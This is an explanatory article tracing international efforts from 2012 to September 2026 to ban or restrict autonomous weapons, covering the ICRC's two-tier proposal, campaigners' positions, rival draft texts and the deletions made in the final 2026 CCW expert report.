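# Proposed Prohibitions on Autonomous Weapons, 2012 to 2026

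## How autonomous weapons came before the United Nations, 2012 to 2020

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Crude versions, such as contact mines at sea, are old, and governments agreed on rules for those mines in 1907. Since 2012 a coalition of campaigners, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, the humanitarian organisation whose work led to the Geneva Conventions) and, later, a majority of governments have pressed for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva, among the parties to a 1980 arms treaty under which any party can block a decision.

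### What the user does not choose

UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but governments have never agreed on a definition, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, acknowledges. The clearest distinguishing feature is that the person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains. After activation, the weapon's sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. The user may know quite well what sort of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one or who will be standing next to it at the time.

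A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person picks the target and decides to fire. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, described a scale of human control in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). A drone has a human "in the loop", a human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can override it, and a fully autonomous weapon leaves humans "out of the loop". Heyns doubted that supervision from "on the loop" would be effective when a machine reaches its decisions in nanoseconds.

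Software that suggests targets for a person to approve also falls outside the definition. UNODA gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them. The ICRC treats such software as a separate subject, but its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) also raises concerns about opaque machine learning in targeting aids. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous; a fixed rule and a sensor are enough.

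Weapons that fit the definition are already in service. The Phalanx gun on American cruisers detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. A related land system, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. A speaker at the meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) explained that the commander decides when to switch C-RAM on, oversees it while it runs and can switch it off. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths, and its bullets self-destruct if they miss. The speaker knew of no reported civilian harm in 11 years. When asked whether the system's speed leaves a human enough time to intervene, the speaker answered only that it runs for limited periods.

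Defining autonomous weapons is a political matter because a definition broad enough to cover a future machine that finds and attacks soldiers will also cover guns like Phalanx, which governments regard as lawful and do not want to give up.

### Three rules and a clause

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, has no rule written specifically for autonomous weapons. The debate centers on three of its general rules.

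- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could break this rule by hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not launch a strike if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying one parked army lorry would not justify bringing down the crowded apartment block beside it.
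- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, to spare civilians and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A gunner who sees that the supposed troop carrier is an ambulance must hold fire.

All three judgements depend on the facts at the moment of the strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them when activating it. The ICRC concludes that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but much harder for a weapon that targets people, whose legal status can change within seconds. A sensor may have difficulty distinguishing a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands from one about to shoulder a weapon. For these reasons, the ICRC proposed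 two bans in 2021, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on those that target people.

Heyns also took the case for autonomous weapons seriously. Robots do not act out of revenge or panic. A frightened soldier may shoot first at an unknown figure, whereas a machine could move closer and return fire only if attacked. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Some lawyers thought that if machines ever complied better than people, states might have a duty to use them. Heyns thought that whether a machine could comply depended on the setting. A system that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might meet the rules, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

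Better engineering could in principle resolve objections of this kind, but not the one Heyns called overriding, that a machine should not decide to kill a human being at all, even if it would save lives on average. The legal support for this objection comes from the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Under the clause, people in war keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. That support is weak because the clause names no weapon and there is no agreed way to measure public conscience. The ICRC left the clause outside the scope of its 2026 legal analysis.

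### The treaty and its precedent

Governments took the question of autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which now has 128 parties. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions. The rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it, and the parties can add new protocols. They hold a review conference about every five years. The sixth met in 2021, and UNODA lists the seventh for 2026.

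The parties customarily decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Supporters can point out that this rule keeps the major military powers in the room. It also gives each of them a veto, and the states that wanted complete bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated those bans elsewhere.

The CCW has nonetheless banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that they failed because a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the text and most of the rest thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four expert meetings on what such lasers do to eyes and to the people who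 lose their sight. At preparatory talks in January 1995, 25 countries spoke for a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one, but the consensus rule allowed a single country to block it.

Events in 1995 changed the American position. In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, marketed a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support negotiations. The CCW's first review conference adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers on 13 October 1995. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), this was the first time in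 more than a hundred years that governments had banned a specific weapon before it was widely deployed.

Reaching consensus on the protocol required compromise. A few of the states most concerned settled the central articles among themselves and presented the wording as the only one possible, and many other governments said they would have liked something stricter. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use laser range-finders and target designators, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

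Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers, which shows that a consensus body can act early once the last objector gives way. It is less clear how far that lesson applies to autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were one kind of device designed to cause one kind of injury, so the drafters could distinguish them from the lasers that armies wanted to keep. Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might be harder to restrict than others because they combine different technologies, many of which have civilian uses.

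### From a campaign to a group of experts

Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, had raised the subject of lethal robots with the UN General Assembly in 2010. The call for a ban reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations wanted governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" pre-emptively. They argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that hold soldiers back from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible afterwards would weaken the law's power to deter. The report's summary cites predictions by some military and robotics experts that the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

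Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it barred developing and fielding lethal autonomous robots unless officials followed set approval procedures. Heyns welcomed this as a form of moratorium. In *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interpreted it as a general prohibition for five to ten years, with loopholes.

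The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began work in London on 23 April 2013. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*, a steering committee of nine non-governmental organisations led it. On 30 May, Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes the debate that followed as the first among states on the subject in any international forum.

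Heyns asked for less than the campaigners did. He recommended that each state suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on an international framework, and that a panel of experts propose one within a year. He urged governments to act quickly because, as with other technologies, people would know too little about a weapon's risks to write good rules before it existed, but if they waited until it did, those with a stake in it might prevent any rules at all.

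Governments took up neither the moratorium nor the panel. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that the response may have been slow because the autonomous weapons of the time had caused little public outrage. States did agree, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, to discuss the issue within the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that in November 2013 the convention's 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The CCW deals with only part of the law of war, so Heyns's concerns about police use and targeted killing away from battlefields had no natural place on its agenda. Moving the discussion there also made it subject to the consensus rule.

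The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The ICRC found broad agreement by the third year that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons and the use of force. These adjectives hid considerable disagreement about how much control was required, and what kind. Campaigners came to use "meaningful human control" to describe what a treaty should require.

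In December 2016 the CCW's fifth review conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, and *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) reports on the second day's exchanges. A French brigadier wanted the group to consider only future, fully autonomous weapons, over which the military hierarchy would have no control. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to leaving out existing technology. A Russian law professor argued that states were not ready for a binding treaty without a definition. Because the group works by consensus, requiring a definition first could delay a treaty indefinitely.

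Participants in the same session disagreed over whether existing law was enough. France said that existing IHL was sufficient. Russia said the problem was poor compliance with IHL rather than gaps in its rules. A British officer thought that national weapons reviews, in which each state checks whether a new weapon is lawful, were the best way to assess autonomous weapons. Brazil thought such reviews were not enough and wanted a common international standard. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC gave what seems the strongest reply to the defenders of existing law. She argued that states reviewing the same new technology alone, each with its own idea of how predictable a weapon must be, would reach different answers.

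The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records proposals for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and for a mandate to negotiate one. Other delegations preferred a political declaration that would affirm human control and accountability but would not be legally binding. Still others wanted to keep discussing how existing obligations apply and to share good practice on weapons reviews, and some saw no need for any new legal measure. The report does not identify which states held which view.

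All of them could accept a set of guiding principles. The group affirmed ten in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties to the CCW endorsed the full list that year. The two that matter most for what came later are that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others deal with a responsible chain of command, legal reviews of new weapons, and safeguards against hacking and against acquisition by terrorists. Another is that the technology should not be described in human terms. The eleventh, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is that the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law.

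Much of this restated duties that states already had. Some of the wording also protected particular positions. One principle is that governments should consider how the technology might help them uphold IHL, which suited those who expected humanitarian benefits. Another is that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue, which suited those content with its consensus rule. The principles contain no definition of an autonomous weapon and no prohibition, and they do not specify how much human control is enough. The group stated that adopting them did not prejudge the choice among a treaty, a declaration and existing law.

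The parties gave the group two more years to agree on recommendations. The group ended its 2020 round in April 2021 without agreeing on a substantive report, and the chair's summary set out much the same four options as in 2018.

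## The Red Cross proposal and the two-tier treaty model, 2021 to 2023

On 12 May 2021, a few weeks after the experts' 2020 round ended without an agreed report, the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, told diplomats that governments should adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The organisation had asked for international limits since 2015 but had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared military practice. The position the ICRC (2021) published that day calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, and limits on all the rest.

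The ICRC has no vote in the CCW, and its recommendations are not binding. Governments listen to it because it did preparatory work for much of the law of war, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A defence ministry would also find it harder to dismiss than a campaign group, because it accepts that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. In a 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC wrote that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

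### Unpredictable weapons

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because of their design or use. Every autonomous weapon involves some uncertainty, but the ICRC is concerned here with weapons whose users cannot reasonably say what would set off a strike.

The legal argument for this ban starts from a rule that already binds every state. Nobody may use a weapon that cannot be aimed reliably at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A commander who does not know what will trigger a weapon can neither aim it reliably nor limit its effects. If the software is opaque, the lawyer who reviews the weapon beforehand cannot predict what will trigger it either, and after a wrongful strike nobody could explain why it hit one house rather than another. The ban would therefore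 mostly specify which autonomous weapons existing law already forbids. The ethical argument is that a decision to use force is morally responsible only if a person has deliberated about it, which is hardly possible when the effects are unknown.

In the legal paper it first published in October 2025, the ICRC named the technologies it had in mind, including machine learning that continues to change a weapon's behaviour after launch. It also named complex swarms, whose members can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, so a commander can predict it only in terms of probabilities. The ICRC concluded that learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It added that even a weapon that had passed its legal review could be used unlawfully if the user did not know how darkness, weather or enemy decoys affected its sensors, which it compared to firing blind.

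### Weapons that target people

The second ban would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", and it goes further than existing law. The legal argument for it is that a person's protection depends on conduct and intention, which a target profile cannot capture. The ICRC paper of 2025 gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Someone who steals them to sell remains protected, but someone who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. A sensor would register much the same movements in both cases. Surrender is also hard to recognise, since France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

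The 2025 paper also argued that a swarm of anti-personnel weapons might leave no survivors if it could not recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

These arguments do not prove that every such use would be illegal. The ICRC itself says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which the weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. A complete ban therefore also needs the ethical argument against what the ICRC in 2021 called "death by algorithm". Unlike people, weapons have no moral agency, so when a sensor and a program determine who dies, nobody has made a responsible decision about that person, whose life has been reduced to data. A soldier may also decline to shoot someone he could lawfully kill, and the weapon removes that possibility of restraint.

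The ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use in 2021 apart from landmines, and presented its proposed ban as a way to write existing practice into law. That practice was already in some doubt. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* (2021) pointed to a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. Its wording does not make clear whether any of those strikes took place without a human choosing the target.

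### Limits on the rest

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to four kinds of limit that the ICRC drew largely from what armies already do. The weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars or warships, and not civilian trucks that enemy troops have taken over. Limits on duration, area and scale would keep each attack small enough for a commander to foresee its effects. The weapons could operate only where there are no civilians, for instance on the high seas far from shipping lanes. A human would supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

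In 2021 the ICRC offered the restrictions on targets and places as examples of what states might adopt. By 2025 it was saying that new rules must contain them. It was more flexible on supervision, requiring that users be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible, and that the weapon be able to destroy or neutralise itself where this is not feasible.

### The campaigners' version

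The campaign began by demanding a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". By 2019 Article 36, a British member organisation, was proposing a more layered structure for regulation. Moyes (2019), *Autonomy in weapons systems*, included in that structure a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) calls for a general obligation to keep meaningful human control, bans on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and "positive obligations" covering everything else. Article 36 (2024) specified that these obligations require users to understand the weapon and what triggers it, assess where they intend to use it, and limit how long and over what area it runs.

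Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want the same ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although the campaign puts less weight on the risk of mistakes. It would forbid such weapons "even when used with human control".

For the other ban, the ICRC asks whether the user can foresee the weapon's effects, while the campaign asks whether the user can control the weapon. The campaign's examples are a weapon whose location or running time nobody can limit, and one that can change its own mission, such as the type of target, without human approval. Suppose an underwater drone reliably attacks one class of submarine but has no timer and no recall signal. Its user could predict what it would hit but not limit when or where, so the campaign would ban it outright. Under the ICRC's scheme, it might escape the ban on unpredictable weapons but break the limits on duration and area. The two tests will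 usually cover the same weapons, because a weapon's effects become harder to predict the longer and farther it roams. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text did not list it as a requirement.

The ICRC's proposal is stricter than Article 36's on the weapons that would remain legal, because it would confine them to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) covers policing as well as war, citing the rights to life and peaceful assembly, and it calls for negotiations in a forum where no state has a veto. The ICRC has supported efforts both inside and outside the CCW.

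### Two tiers, and what belongs in the first

Within days of Maurer's speech, Article 36 described the ICRC's structure as an emerging consensus. It noted that an ethics committee of the French defence ministry had also divided autonomous weapons into those that were unacceptable and those that needed regulation. Diplomats came to use the term "two-tier approach" for banning some autonomous weapons and restricting all the others.

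The approach eased the dispute over definitions. Governments could accept a broad definition that included guns like Phalanx, because meeting the definition no longer meant a ban. Article 36 explains that anti-missile guns would fall in the second tier because their crews know what triggers them and control where and for how long they run, and because the guns fire at missiles rather than people. Governments that agreed on two tiers could still disagree about almost everything in the first tier.

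Eleven states, seven of them Latin American, put forward the United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* in August 2022. It would be binding and would forbid states to develop, possess, transfer or use autonomous weapons designed to attack "outside meaningful human control". States would also have to maintain that control throughout a weapon's life and report every year on their compliance. The draft does not ban targeting people as such, though it specifically mentions weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, combatants and those out of the fight.

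The draft's central ban joins two conditions with "and": the weapon must operate outside meaningful human control, and its use must also violate the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban would not cover a weapon under nobody's control if its use complied with both. The drafters may not have intended this, but a government could use the wording as a loophole.

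The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom responded in March 2023 with a United Nations document, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under these articles, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or for which no commander would be responsible. The articles also include limits on targets, duration, area and scale similar to the ICRC's, but as precautions for designers to consider. The last article provides that the text creates no legal obligation. The text is two-tier in form, but its first tier prohibits only what the six governments already considered unlawful.

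China's first tier is narrower still. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China proposed in 2022 to ban only weapons that are lethal, operate with no possibility of human intervention, cannot be terminated, strike indiscriminately, and evolve beyond human control. A weapon must have all five traits to be banned, so one with a working off switch would be allowed under this tier. Armies are unlikely to want a weapon with all five, and because indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, the ban would add nothing to what IHL forbids.

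### Where the military powers stand

China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. Its delegates describe this as balancing humanitarian principles with legitimate security needs. The Lieber Institute article is more sceptical, arguing that the position requires little of China while its armed forces develop weapons with supervised autonomy.

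The United States argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that some of them may spare civilians. The six-state draft directs commanders to consider using an autonomous weapon where doing so would itself be a feasible precaution. The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, had earlier defended existing law against the campaign's call for a ban. They argued that the law of war delicately balances military necessity and humanity, and that misapplying its rules upsets that balance and puts states' compliance at risk.

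Russia has held since the first expert meetings that states should comply better with existing international humanitarian law rather than write new rules. India has called a binding treaty premature and does not want rules that would widen the technological gap between states. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) attributes such resistance to the military value of autonomy, which is hard to give up at a time when arms control in general is doing badly. Sauer still considers regulation necessary and feasible.

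### Testing the lines

The ICRC argues that the law can bar a machine from attacking an enemy combatant whom a soldier may lawfully shoot, because lawful targets have never been open to attack by every means. States banned exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 to protect soldiers, but still allowed comparable weapons for use against equipment. These precedents give the argument only limited support, because both bans dealt with especially cruel injuries, and a bullet from an autonomous gun wounds no worse than one from a rifle.

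Critics can also point to places where mistakes are unlikely, such as a fenced border strip that no civilian enters. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) objects that anyone found inside the fence would have to show that they were not a target, whereas the law requires the attacker to show that they were. This objection is serious for civilians who stray in, but it does not cover a soldier who crosses the strip to attack. The only remaining argument against using the weapon on that soldier is the one from dignity, and a government that rejects it has little reason to accept a complete ban.

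Nobody has proposed a numerical limit on how unpredictable an autonomous weapon may be. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. Article 36 would have the treaty state the general rule and leave states to assess particular technologies, such as a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank, as they appear. The law of war already uses terms like "excessive" and "feasible", so a vague standard can still be workable. But states would apply this one through their own weapons reviews, which the ICRC's Kathleen Lawand had expected to produce different results. SIPRI (2023) found that how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons was still partly unclear or disputed.

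The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that recognise soldiers but allow those that recognise tanks, even though these would also kill the crew. In a note to its position, the ICRC concedes that ethical concerns could also arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Article 36 goes further and argues that many of its objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, so a ban on anti-personnel systems is not enough. The deaths of the crew make the ICRC's distinction less convincing morally than legally. The legal argument is that a person may surrender in a second, while a tank remains a military objective from one hour to the next. States drew a similar line in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines and left anti-vehicle mines legal.

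The ICRC disputes the claim that autonomy may make attacks more precise. An autonomous weapon may hit what its sensors select, but its user knows less about what that will be, and armies can use better sensors and guidance without giving up the choice of target. The ICRC also argues for comparing people who use weapons against targets they have chosen with people who use weapons against targets they have not, rather than comparing humans with machines. It based its argument on how the weapons work and offered no measurements. The argument is persuasive for attacks on a crowded street, but less so for defence against missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner to respond. Even if autonomy did improve accuracy, that would answer only the legal objections to using these weapons against people, not the ethical ones.

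**A ban on software is hard to verify.** The ICRC observes that a remote-controlled weapon may need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to begin firing by itself. Article 36 gives the example of an armed drone that is part of an autonomous weapon if a separate computer directs its fire, but not if an operator does. An inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. The Lieber Institute article notes that the major powers disclose little about their national weapons reviews, so these reviews offer little reassurance.

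Supporters of a treaty can reply that much of the law of war has no inspectors. States investigate afterwards whether pilots obeyed the rule of proportionality, rather than verifying in advance that they will. *Draft Protocol VI* would have states register and track their autonomous weapons so that investigators could establish who was responsible for a violation. These records could help expose violations, at least in a state willing to open them, but they would not stop a government from preparing the software in secret. That matters most to states that fear a rival will do so.

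### What governments agreed to

The CCW's parties had their first chance to act on the ICRC's proposal at the Sixth Review Conference, from 13 to 17 December 2021. They had little to build on because Russia, India and Cuba in particular had opposed most of that year's draft report, according to SIPRI, and the chair had to issue it as a personal summary. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking the existing protocols as one example, but it did not authorise treaty negotiations.

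Acheson (2022) recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* that Russia blocked the group from meeting formally in March 2022, and the chair held informal sessions instead. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, much as in 2018. It also lists a newer option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". This was the two-tier idea in the form that the United States and its partners would soon develop.

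That October, Austria read out a joint statement for 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The statement said people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons so that their use complies with the law. "Appropriate" is a weaker commitment than "meaningful", which probably helped so many states sign. The statement also opened a second track in New York, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, in December 2023.

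The experts in Geneva adopted another report in May 2023, which states that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation. The report does not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC (2023) welcomed it as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that governments could build on, and asked for more specific rules, some of which had been in the chair's draft.

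## The text drafted by government experts, 2024 to September 2026

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts a more definite task than before. According to a United Nations document from the 2024 session, the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could still work on what the instrument might contain. The group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

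Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At the second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft combining governments' proposals, which he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) reports that 42 states announced in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from this draft. Their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the draft's elements a "sufficient basis for negotiations", though the states were willing to keep improving it.

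### The version of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) has five parts and opens with the caveat that no part has consensus until the whole text does.

The first part of the text characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, or if it can be used only to damage objects. The November 2024 version, which Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, had "identify and/or select". The later wording is narrower because it requires both. The group also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

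The second part of the text restates that IHL applies to these weapons. The third begins with prohibitions, most of which also restate existing law. It prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, and it prohibits directing any autonomous weapon at civilians.

The most important prohibition covers weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent the law requires in the particular situation. A commander who cannot tell how many vehicles a swarm will strike, or where, may not launch it. This clause is the closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it is narrower because the ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects nobody can explain. A weapon with opaque software could pass the December test if its user could keep its effects within lawful limits, for instance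 by sending it over an empty stretch of sea.

Under one clause, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures. This went clearly beyond the law on how weapons may be used. Disarmament treaties commonly contain such duties.

**What people must do.** The draft then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

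- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Users restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
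- Users keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

IHL already requires attackers to limit a weapon's effects, but it does not prescribe these specific measures, which give commanders and weapons engineers something concrete to check. However, the draft uses "should" for the whole list and sets no maximum area or running time.

**Reviews and responsibility.** The fourth part recommends legal reviews of new weapons and significant modifications, realistic testing, and measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily. States that belong to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already have to review new weapons. For other states, and in most of its testing measures, the draft goes beyond existing duties, but again only by recommendation. The fifth part mostly restates that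 states and individuals remain responsible for what they do with the weapons. It also recommends training and understandable interfaces, and requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

The December draft mostly used firm language for rules that already existed and "should" for new measures. Exceptions included the duty not to manufacture or stockpile unlawful systems and a clause under which states "must" take the agreed rules into account when designing and developing the weapons, but neither survived the final session.

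### From the July draft to the adopted report

In den Bosch circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026, and the group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft paragraph by paragraph. It shows that the draft strengthened the December version by requiring states to ensure that the weapons were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, all new terms, but weakened it by dropping the restriction to military objects.

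Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group cut before adopting its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table combines that list with the chair's explanations and the ICRC's paper.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer unlawful systems | Present | Present | Absent |
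| Duty to apply the rules in design and development | Present | Present | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Restriction to military objects | Present, as "should" | Absent | Not restored |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |

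Late in the drafting, on the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch told delegates that he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the removal. Germany said for the record that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations.

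The same revision dropped explainability. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States asked the group to delete the rest of the paragraph, which covered predictability, reliability and traceability. Israel supported the request, objecting that the terms set no precise standard and had no clear relation to IHL. Turkey wanted a qualifier, arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and that it could not see how to hold people accountable without being able to trace what a system had done. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate collateral damage from a weapon whose effects it could not predict.

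The Swiss question is hard to answer. A commander who has to anticipate a weapon's effects needs the weapon to be predictable to some degree, so deleting the word leaves the legal duty in place but removes a requirement that engineers could have tested before the weapon reached a commander.

Russia asked to delete the clause on design and development, which it considered redundant. Pakistan answered that if the clause was redundant, keeping it would do little harm. Russia also wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and called the change stylistic. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru preferred the original because an explicit prohibition reflects the two-tier approach, though Norway conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same. Russia probably prevailed, because according to another United Nations transcript,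 Turkey made a statement hours before the adoption that included the paragraph among those "expressed as must".

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had removed wording on predictability and reliability, ethical considerations and human checking of targets. The record supports the claim that the wording on predictability and reliability was removed, but the United States and Israel asked for that deletion, in the meeting of 3 September. Human Rights Watch confirms that the reference to ethical considerations was also removed. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not specify who asked for each cut.

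The documents give less support to the claim about human checking. The December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations, but it never required a person to check each target, which would have made the weapon no longer autonomous. Human Rights Watch does not list such a deletion, and it credits the adopted report with affirming that human control and judgement are necessary. The human's role did change, but less obviously.

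### Control and human judgement

On 1 September the group discussed the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the new order because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Portugal was concerned that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new phrase because the paragraph specified that humans exercise control.

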